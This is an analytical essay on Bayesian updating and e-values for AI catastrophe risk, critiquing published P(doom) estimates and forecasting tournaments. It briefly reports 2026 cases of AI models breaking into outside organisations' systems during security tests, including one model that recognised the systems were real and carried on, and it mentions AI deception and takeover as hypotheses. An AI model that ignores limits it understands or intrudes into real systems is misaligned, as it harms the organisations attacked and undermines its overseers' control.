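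Most quoted ratios appear only after the event, when almost any outcome can be made to fit the hypothesis. Suppose a model obeys a shutdown command, and a commentator takes this as a sign that it is hiding its aims. He would have taken resistance as a sign of this too. If he assigns a factor of 3 in both cases, his factor averages 3 whether or not the model is hiding its aims. A careful Bayesian may have had definite probabilities in mind before the event, but nobody else can check them unless she wrote them down at the time.

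According to *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, the first requirement for a likelihood ratio is to know each hypothesis in enough mechanistic detail to work out what else would happen if it were true. This is easy for a biased coin but hard for somebody else's theory of how AI development will go. A commentator who cannot describe a world without a catastrophe has no basis for the 10%.

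### Counting the quiet years

A stated factor of 3 can be correct only if the incident had at most a one-in-three chance of happening under the null. If it had a 50% chance without a catastrophe, it would need a 150% chance with one, which is impossible.

A year without incidents also has to lower the odds. Suppose the analyst multiplies her odds by 3 after each year with an incident and leaves them unchanged after a quiet year. Under the null, in which no catastrophe is coming, her yearly factor averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the expected product after 20 years is 38. The correct factor for a quiet year is 0.78, which is easy to forget because nothing happened to prompt an update.

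### Every world without a catastrophe

"No catastrophe" is a composite null that covers very different worlds. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne with four ways for humanity to survive. AI may hit a technical plateau, humanity may ban the dangerous research, powerful systems may turn out to have harmless goals, or people may detect and disable the dangerous ones. Incidents should be common in the last world, since detecting dangerous systems produces reports of them.

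Suppose the analyst's 10% is the equally weighted average of these four chances:

| World without a catastrophe | Chance of an incident | Average of her factor |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 2% | 0.82 |
| Ban on research | 2% | 0.82 |
| Harmless goals | 6% | 0.91 |
| Successful oversight | 30% | 1.44 |

Her factor averages 1 over the four worlds together but 1.44 in the world of successful oversight. In that world, an incident is just as likely as it is before a catastrophe, so any function of this one observation has the same average in both cases. A valid e-value computed from it therefore averages at most 1 even when a catastrophe is coming, and cannot be expected to count against the null. She would need evidence that distinguishes a catastrophe from successful oversight, such as whether the operators caught the deception in time.

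Grossi also considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. If each of the four known stories has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%. Adding a catch-all for unknown stories, also given 50%, halves this to 3.1%. If the catch-all instead contains four stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. He concludes that the catch-all supports neither a number nor a range. The difficulty is more specific for an e-value, because the analyst would have to bound the chance of an incident in worlds she cannot describe.

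### Reporting only the largest factor

Suppose a reporter examines several independent areas each year, such as cyberattacks, deception in tests and failures of oversight. In each area, the factor is 3 with probability 10% under the null and about 0.78 otherwise, so every factor is a valid e-value. The reporter publishes only the largest factor.

| Areas examined | Chance that he publishes a 3 | Average of the published factor |
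|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 41% | 1.69 |
| 10 | 65% | 2.23 |
| 20 | 88% | 2.73 |

Each published factor of 3 is calculated honestly, but when a reporter examines 20 areas, readers see one in most years whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Averaging the published factors doesn't fix this. If five such reporters each examine five areas, the average of their published factors still has an expectation of 1.69. If they work independently, the product of those factors has an expectation of about 14.

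A reader who knows how many factors the reporter examined can correct for selective reporting by counting every unpublished factor as 0. If the reporter examined 20 factors and published three, each equal to 3, the average is 9/20 = 0.45. This is valid because it can never exceed the true average of all 20. The correction fails if the number examined is unknown, as it usually is for readers of news and forum posts. A sceptic may also select in the other direction, publishing only the factors below 1.

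### Disagreement about the likelihoods

An argument from forum debates in 2026 casts doubt on the ratios themselves. On this argument, the chance of an asteroid strike is stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks, because everyone accepts the same orbital mechanics and routine observations bear on the answer, but people disagree about the mechanism of an AI catastrophe. Two frameworks may fit the history of AI so far equally well, in which case the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and everyone stays close to their priors. A new event, such as a new model discovering many unknown security flaws, could also move the frameworks' estimates in opposite directions, and the gap between them would then fluctuate instead of steadily shrinking.

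If a catastrophe means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can confirm that one has occurred. Two analysts who make this definition precise in different ways are assigning probabilities to different events.

One critic replied with a thought experiment in which intelligent aliens, whose planet has never been struck by a meteor, see one the size of the Moon approaching. The critic argued that they would hardly call their chance of extinction unknowable. The argument's defender agreed, because the aliens understand gravity and so don't dispute the mechanism. The critic also held that strong evidence is common, because both sides rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics that everyday knowledge can test. The defender answered that even a large amount of data can't settle the question unless the hypotheses predict different data.

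The argument's weakest premise is the empirical claim that rival frameworks fit the record equally well. In the forecasts discussed below, groups give quite different probabilities to events only a few years away. The point that the same evidence can count in opposite directions under different frameworks is harder to answer, and it matters for merging. Suppose one framework gives an incident a 30% chance before a catastrophe and 10% otherwise, while another gives it 20% and 40%. The Bayes factors are 3 and 0.5, and each is valid under its own framework's null.

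The two likelihood ratios average 1.75 for an incident and 1.06 for a quiet year. This average has an expectation of 1.13 under the first framework's null and 1.33 under the second's, so it isn't an e-value for either. Averaging e-values gives another e-value if they share a null, but people who disagree about what happens without a catastrophe are using different nulls.

The remedy proposed in the debate is for the two sides to name observable precursors of a catastrophe and agree beforehand whether each observation would raise or lower their estimates of the risk. This would meet the requirement to fix the function in advance, at least for the direction of the update.

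### Likelihood ratios, posteriors and degrees of belief

A ratio that isn't an e-value may still be the most useful number to exchange. Suppose one person goes from 80% to 99% and another goes from 0.2% to 5%. The first multiplied her odds by about 25 and the second by about 26, so they agree about the evidence and differ only in their priors. *Bayesian updating in real life* also treats priors as unnecessary for discussing updates, and attributes most of the benefit to working through each step.

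It also warns about double counting. Someone whose theory of AI made GPT-4 surprising should count that surprise once. Once one method for steering such models has worked, it is not much more surprising when a second one does, so a string of papers on new steering methods may add little evidence. A person who doesn't keep track can remember many small updates in the same direction that were in effect the same judgement.

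Posteriors are worse for combining than likelihood ratios, because they can't be combined without knowing the experts' priors. In an example from *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), two independent experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and the standard Bayesian combination gives 4.2%. That calculation assumes a prior of 50%, so both experts appear to have seen evidence against a catastrophe. If both had instead started from 1%, their evidence would amount to factors of 17 and 25 in favour of one. Multiplying these factors gives a posterior of 81%, and averaging them gives 18%.

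Lohn proposes relying less on probability. He argues that ignorance, not randomness, is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk. He illustrates this with a die on which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Only two sides are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, and the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between the two measures ignorance, which a single probability doesn't show.

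Lohn cites a study in which a concerned group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would then have a Belief of 0.4995 that no catastrophe will occur, and the concerned group a Belief of only 0.0015. The groups would disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know. He recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence for a risk is and how strong the evidence against it is.

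This seems a good way to find out what people disagree about. It doesn't replace a merging rule, because the analyst still has to decide whether the evidence is independent or shared. Lohn multiplies the degrees of belief for independent experts, and takes a kind of geometric mean for experts who read the same articles. He acknowledges that the available techniques give varied and sometimes paradoxical results, and that people may find Belief no easier to estimate than probability. Unlike an e-value of 20, a Belief of 0.05 also doesn't limit how often an analyst will be misled.

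### E-values from rival forecasts

Two camps can produce a genuine e-value by publishing probabilities for the same future event. If the sceptics say *p* and the concerned say *q*, the e-value against the sceptics' forecast is

$$E=\begin{cases} q/p & \text{if the event happens,}\\ (1-q)/(1-p) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

With *p* = 10% and *q* = 30%, these are 3 and 0.78 again. The null is now a published number, so anyone can check that the average is 1 if the sceptics' figure, *p*, is correct. If *q* exceeds *p* and the true chance is lower than *p*, the average is below 1, so the ratio is still an e-value.

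A large value counts against the sceptics' 10%, but it does not show that 30% is closer to the truth. To test that, *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives a different e-value for each way of scoring forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Under this score, the sceptics do at least as well as their rivals on average whenever the true chance is 20% or less, since 20% is midway between the two forecasts. The e-value is then the likelihood ratio of 30% to 20%, which is 1.5 if the event happens and 0.875 if it doesn't.

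If both camps issue each forecast after the previous outcome is known, the e-values are sequential and the analyst may multiply them. The null is that the sceptics' forecast was right each time, given what was known then. If the camps instead issue a three-year forecast every year, they make the second forecast before they know the first outcome. Henzi and Ziegel split such overlapping forecasts into chains that don't overlap: years 1, 4 and 7, then 2, 5 and 8, then 3, 6 and 9. They multiply the e-values within each chain and average the three products. If all the questions are open at once, each chain contains one forecast, so the method reduces to averaging the e-values.

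With e-values, the analyst can check the results as forecasts resolve and stop at any time, at least when the forecasts don't overlap. In one of Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, a standard test applied three times before the end rejected a true null 12% of the time instead of 5%. However, e-values are less sensitive. Henzi and Ziegel compared two methods of forecasting rain at four European airports. For five-day forecasts at Brussels, the standard p-value was 0.0002 and the e-value was 17, though p-values and e-values mostly led to the same conclusions over the whole study.

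Their null is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other every time, so rejecting it shows only that the other was better on some occasions. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) instead tracks the average difference between two forecasters' scores, using running e-values that remain valid whenever the analyst stops. Its example compares FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for Major League Baseball games with those of Las Vegas bookmakers.

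### What the 2022 tournament yields

The nearest thing to such a contest over AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate forecasting). *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved, and gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that came true. The first three are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

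| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The product of the four ratios is 65. But everyone forecast in 2022, before any results were known, and fast progress in AI would raise all four scores together. The superforecasters gave no joint probabilities, so the null hypothesis that their forecasts were right allows any dependence between the results. The analyst therefore has to average the four ratios, which gives 2.9, mild evidence against the superforecasters' numbers.

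Even the 2.9 rests on two assumptions. One is that the possible outcomes were fixed in advance, so that each group's probability is for a definite range of scores. The probability of "this score or higher" doesn't meet this condition, because the cut-off depends on the score. Suppose the sceptics give 50%, 30% and 20% to low, middling and high scores, and their rivals give 20%, 30% and 50%. The ratios for "this score or higher" are then 1, 1.6 and 2.5. If the sceptics are right, these average 1.48, which is above the limit of 1 for an e-value.

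The other assumption is that the analyst chose these four questions beforehand. They were among the institute's most striking results. The full set of 38 also covered climate technology, weapons and other indicators of AI progress. If the remaining 34 e-values averaged 1, the average over all 38 would be only 1.2. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on these questions, finds the two groups about equally accurate overall.

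A cleaner test, already under way, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and domain experts 9%, so the e-value against the superforecasters will be 9 if he does and 0.92 if he doesn't. More recent surveys could also be used if they record probabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that median forecasts were roughly right on several benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. But a median alone doesn't assign a probability to the result, so it yields no likelihood ratio.

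### Why such tests stop short of the catastrophe

None of these e-values is evidence about the catastrophe itself. In the same tournament, superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.4% and domain experts put it at 3%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that survival to 2100 would provide little evidence about who was right. Survival would give an e-value of 0.996/0.97, or 1.03 (0.04 bits), against the experts. An e-value of 20 would require over a hundred independent worlds, all of which survived. Nobody could observe extinction, which would give a factor of 7.5 against the superforecasters.

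A reader might hope to use the near-term record to decide which group to trust about 2100. If she starts by trusting the two groups equally, her probability of extinction is 1.7%. If she then treats the 2.9 as a Bayes factor in the experts' favour, her probability rises to 2.3%. Even if the experts had a perfect record, it could not rise above the 3% that they give.

This also assumes that people who forecast benchmarks well forecast extinction well. The institute found no sign of that, as the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on the long-term risks were all close to zero. Concerned and sceptical forecasters have worked together to find the near-term questions that would most change their minds. They expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 1 percentage point of a gap of roughly 20.

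### E-values in testing AI models

E-values work better for failures that developers can observe many times. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* applies them to the settings of a trained model, such as how random its answers are or how strict its safety filters are. Developers usually try many settings on a sample of tasks and keep the one with the fewest errors. This repeats the reporter's mistake, because the chosen setting may have done well by chance. They can instead test, for each setting, the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above a tolerated level.

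Suppose the tolerated error rate is 5%. A tester starts with 1 and multiplies it by 1.025 for every correct answer and by 0.525 for every error. At a true error rate of 5% the factor averages 1, and at higher rates it averages less. If a model answers 122 independent questions in a row correctly, the product reaches 20. If the tester tries ten settings and accepts only those whose product reaches 200, the chance of accepting any setting with an error rate above 5% is at most 10 × 1/200, or 5%. This bound holds even if she tests every setting on the same questions.

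## What do the merging rules yield for published AI risk updates?

P(doom) is the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably bad. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) put a number on every step of his reasoning, so a reader can apply the merging rules to his evidence. Robins, then a mathematics student at George Washington University, estimated an "inside view" from his own understanding of the technology, then cut it to about a tenth to allow for three outside considerations. How much these considerations should lower the estimate depends partly on how they are related to each other.

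### The inside view

Robins took his framework from Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk. Shapira lists eleven claims, for example that powerful AI is far off or that people will be able to control it, and argues that anyone who rejects AI doom must accept at least one of them. Robins assigned probabilities to the claims and multiplied them along the branches.

In the version he updated on 23 June 2025, Robins gives an 85% chance that AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks arrives by 2040. He then estimates the chances that it far exceeds human intelligence (99%), that it can do physical harm (99%), that its intelligence doesn't make it good (70%), that it tries to take over (75%), that efforts to align it with human wishes fail (80%), that nobody stops it in time (80%) and that it doesn't spare us (99%). These probabilities multiply to 27.7%.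 Robins puts another 49% on futures in which such AI arrives but isn't a hostile threat, and gives those a one-in-five chance of ending badly anyway, which adds 9.8 percentage points and brings the total to 37.5%.

In the original version, of 12 June, the chance that AI would try to take over was 50%, and the total was 30.6%. Robins then read a paper by Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in its models, and lowered his probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. The headline figure was 2.76% in the 12 June version and 3.38% in the update. Both versions use the same three Bayes factors.

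### Three factors, all pointing down

| Evidence | Factor for catastrophe | Factor against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of humanity's doom failed | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Superforecasters think humanity will probably be fine | 0.2 | 5 |
| AI developers and top officials seem to think so too | 0.6 | 1.67 |

The three factors in the first column multiply to 0.09, and Robins multiplied his inside view of 37.5% by that to get 3.38%. But a Bayes factor multiplies odds, not probabilities. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6, which the three factors reduce to 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. Going from 37.5% to 3.38% takes a Bayes factor of 17 against catastrophe, while the three stated factors give only 11.

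The error matters most when the starting probability is high. One reader noticed that these factors could never give an answer above 9%, because they would reduce even an inside view of 100% to 9%. Applied to odds, the same factors would reduce an inside view of 99% to about 90%.

The calculation makes more sense if the 0.2 is a weight rather than a Bayes factor. Robins relied on a 2023 study in which sceptical forecasters gave an average probability of 0.12%. Giving them 80% of the weight and his own inside view of 37.5% the other 20% produces 7.6%, almost the same as multiplying 37.5% by 0.2. A year later he described his old treatment of the superforecasters as an 80% weight. But he called the numbers Bayes factors in 2025, so they can be used to test the rules for merging Bayes factors.

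### Which opinions belong together?

All three factors count against catastrophe, so catastrophe from AI is the null here and its absence is the alternative. The numbers to merge are the reciprocals in the last column. (Robins chose them after seeing the evidence, so the merged results aren't e-values.)

A reader objected that the apparent calm of people at AI companies shouldn't count as independent of the superforecasters' opinions. The two groups follow the same research and use the same models, so if a catastrophe is coming for reasons nobody has understood, both are likely to miss it. The reader added that any concern among the insiders might instead be evidence of danger, since their jobs give them a motive to play it down.

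In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira raises the same problem with his podcast guest, Robins, telling him that multiplying the factors assumes they are independent and that no others matter. At one point Robins himself treats the opinions of superforecasters and insiders together, as deference to people with expertise. That suggests putting those two factors in one group, which averages 3.33, and the failed predictions of doom, with a factor of 1.33, in another. The grouped rule gives 1.33 × 3.33 = 4.4. The product of all three factors is 11.1 and their average is 2.7.

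By the end of the conversation Robins had weakened his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, so the rules can be applied to three sets of numbers:

| Version | Inside view | Robins's result | Product, on odds | Grouped rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.6% | 2.76% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 14% |
| 23 June 2025 | 37.5% | 3.38% | 5.1% | 12% | 18% |
| After the podcast | 37.5% | 8% | 12% | 20% | 26% |

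In the June 23 version, correcting the arithmetic adds less than two percentage points to the result, and averaging instead of multiplying adds another 13. The choice of rule changes the result about as much as the weaker factors that Shapira persuaded Robins to use, and more than the change to the inside view does.

The superforecasters' factor of 5 alone would lower the estimate from 37.5% to 10.7%. Averaging in two weaker items raises it to 18%, even though both also point to a lower risk. A reader who considers the superforecasters by far the best evidence could reduce this effect by choosing a larger weight for them in advance.

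A Bayesian who agreed completely with the objection would compute a lower probability than the grouped result of 12%. Suppose, with invented frequencies, that superforecasters are calm 90% of the time when no catastrophe is coming and 18% of the time when one is. For insiders the figures are 90% and 54%. These frequencies give the stated factors of 5 and 1.67. If the insiders are always calm when the superforecasters are, both are calm 90% of the time without a catastrophe and 18% of the time with one. The factor for the pair is then 5, so the insiders add nothing. Multiplying by 1.33 for the failed predictions gives 6.7, and a probability of 8.3%. The grouped result is more cautious because it doesn't require knowing these frequencies.

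### Factors that may not be evidence

A merging rule cannot correct a bad input. Shapira asked what people would observe up to 2027 if humanity were going to die out that year, and what they would observe if it were not. In both cases, humanity would have survived so far. Robins conceded that he had probably been wrong to call this a Bayes factor, but he kept it in the calculation at 0.8. A factor of 1 seems right for survival alone. The failure of earlier prophecies might still be evidence about the people who make them, but Robins came to think that this comparison was wrong too, because most of those prophets had little connection to the science they were warning about. The only other case he could find of leading experts warning that their own field might cause extinction was nuclear weapons.

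The superforecaster factor has a different problem, which is that the forecasters were judging a somewhat different hypothesis from the one Robins was updating. A forecaster in the 2023 study pointed out that many of the sceptics thought AI would be hugely important and just didn't expect literal extinction. Another reader found that the study's definition also included a collapse of civilisation lasting a million years, and that its organisers had deliberately recruited sceptics. That definition might still exclude an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, whereas Robins uses "doom" more loosely.

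Another reader replaced the inputs with ranges and multiplied independent draws from them, which gave a 90% interval from 1.2% to 2.9%. The reader thought this interval was too narrow, partly because the errors might be correlated, and put their own uncertainty at 0.2% to 20%.

### A weight in place of the factors

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, calls his method of adjusting by Bayes factors "completely wrong". He drops the failed predictions and the calm insiders. He keeps the superforecasters, whose median for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88% in a 2026 survey, and gives them 60% of the weight. His inside view has risen to 42.22%, so

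$$0.6\times0.88\% + 0.4\times42.22\% = 17.42\%.$$

Robins says that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have adjusted logarithmically. Applying the same weights to the logarithms of the odds gives 4.9% instead of his 17.42%. His linear average is equivalent to a Bayes factor of 3.5 against catastrophe, and the logarithmic average to a factor of 14. The 17.42% is close to the 18% that averaging gives for the 2025 factors, but only by coincidence, since the inputs and the method both differ.

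I find the newer method easier to defend, mostly because it doesn't treat a judgement about whom to trust as if it were a measurement of evidence. But it doesn't solve the problem of overlap. The superforecasters know many of the arguments behind the inside view, and a weight of 60% doesn't measure how much of their opinion is new information.

The 2026 inside view is also an example of how one set of events can enter a calculation several times. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Robins cites such behaviour as a reason to halve his probability that intelligence makes AI good, from 30% to 15%. He also treats the incidents as warning shots that got the attention of companies and officials, so he raises the chance that people would stop a dangerous AI from 20% to 30%. Applied to his chain separately, the first change adds 5 percentage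 points to the inside view and the second removes 4. Together they move it by 0.3 points, and nearly all of the rise since 2025 comes from his greater confidence that AI of this kind will arrive by 2040. Outside the chain, he cites the incidents again as a reason to stop counting the insiders' silence as reassurance.

### Four disclosures and one test partner

A reader following the news would have learned of these incidents one at a time. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. OpenAI and Meta described similar cases in their own tests, and Google confirmed one in September. Suppose the reader thinks each disclosure is three times as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming as it is under the null, which is now "no catastrophe". The factor of 3 is only an illustration. If she multiplies the four factors,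 she gets 81.

All four companies had used the same outside firm, Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers. According to Constantin (2026), *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular confirmed that the four companies' breaches were part of one issue and that it had told the developers about it in late July. The public learned of it in stages over seven weeks. Irregular's own statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario".

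The developers' accounts of the cause agree with this. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left models connected to the internet after they had been told they had no access. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its cases.

Here is what the reader gets from different groupings if she starts from a 1% probability of catastrophe:

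| How she groups the four disclosures | Factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 81 | 45% |
| Google and Meta together, the others on their own | 27 | 21% |
| All four together | 3 | 2.9% |

The published facts support the last row, although a reader who knew only that Google and Meta shared a test partner might choose the middle one. Groups can be kept separate only if they are independent when no catastrophe is coming, but even then a mistake in one supplier's test environment exposes all of its customers' models at once.

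Some researchers dispute Irregular's description. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who saw too much "marketing spin" in the firm's report and accused it of making several compromises sound like one. He has a point about the count, since Anthropic alone found six test runs that reached three organisations, and Irregular has an interest in a small number. But the grouping depends on the number of independent causes, and compromises with the same cause belong in one group.

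OpenAI's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July is a better candidate for a separate group. According to SC Media, the models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. If the reader also gives that incident a factor of 3 and puts it in its own group, the combined factor is 9, for a posterior of 8.3%. But the two groups may not be independent. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed the attack, and without that search the six cases might not have been found. To multiply the two factors, the reader should calculate the one for Anthropic's cases given that the attack had already happened and companies were checking their records.

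### What a later disclosure adds

The chain rule does this for the four disclosures as well. Suppose the reader gives the first one a 30% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance otherwise, which gives her factor of 3. She then learns that other companies used the same test environment, with the same fault. Another company's breach is now likely either way, say 90% if a catastrophe is coming and 80% if not, so its conditional factor is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If each of the other three disclosures has that factor, the combined factor is 3 × 1.125³, or about 4.3, which raises her probability from 1% to 4.1%. That factor is a little more than the single group gives and far less than 81.

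With the same numbers, a company that had used the faulty environment, checked its records and found nothing would contribute a factor of 0.5 (0.1/0.2). The reader has to count these clean reports, as well as the quiet years.

The disclosures also contain information about the models, apart from the network fault. Constantin argues that a model acting aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is doing what the exercise asked. On that view, even the first factor of 3 looks generous. Yet Anthropic found that in its most serious case the model recognised in its reasoning that the systems were real, and carried on. If the reader expects catastrophe to come from AI that ignores limits it has understood, that behaviour deserves its own factor, conditional on the network fault. She would then need to know whether the other companies' models did the same, because a headline about break-ins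 would look the same whether four models stopped on noticing or carried on.

### Reading a list of updates

The most useful question for someone who publishes such a list is how far each item would have moved them if they had already counted the ones above it. Robins might answer that, once he knew what the superforecasters thought, the insiders' calm would not have moved him at all. The combined factor for the pair would then be 5, not 8.3. Reversing the order tests this answer. If the insiders come first, with a factor of 1.67, the superforecasters' factor given the insiders must be 3, because the total has to be 5 in either order. An author who still gives 5 for the superforecasters is reporting the factor each item would have alone.

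Often the author won't answer, and the reader has to group the items herself. She should state what connects the items in each group, such as a shared dataset, a shared supplier, or experts who read one another's work, and settle the groups before calculating their effect on the total. Others can then dispute a specific claim, such as that Google's breach had a separate cause.

She should also settle which items are on the list. On the podcast, Shapira offered a new factor for Earth's past mass extinctions, to make the point that anyone can keep adding factors. Robins thought it was weak evidence about the next twenty years. Even an uninformative item changes an average. Adding a factor of 1 to Robins's three leaves the product at 11.1 but lowers the average from 2.7 to 2.25.

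Once she has fixed the groups and the list, she can report the average, the grouped result and the product side by side. For Robins's June 23 version, she would replace "3.38%" with "18% if nothing is known about the dependence, 12% if the expert opinions form one group, and 5% if all three items are independent". For the four disclosures, the factor ranges from 3 to 81. The correct joint factor can still lie outside that range, but the width of the range shows how much the headline figure depends on assuming independence.

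When an author gives only a starting point and a conclusion, the reader can work backwards to the combined Bayes factor the evidence must supply. One forum commenter described starting from about 0.1% for extinction through an accident with some powerful new technology, and ending near 10% for AI. That update requires a combined factor of about 111. Seven independent items with a factor of 2 each would be enough, and so would three independent groups of items with an average factor of 4.8 in each group. If the author can't defend any independence, the factors have to be averaged. The average reaches 111 only if at least one item has a factor of 111 or more, and the reader can ask which item that is.
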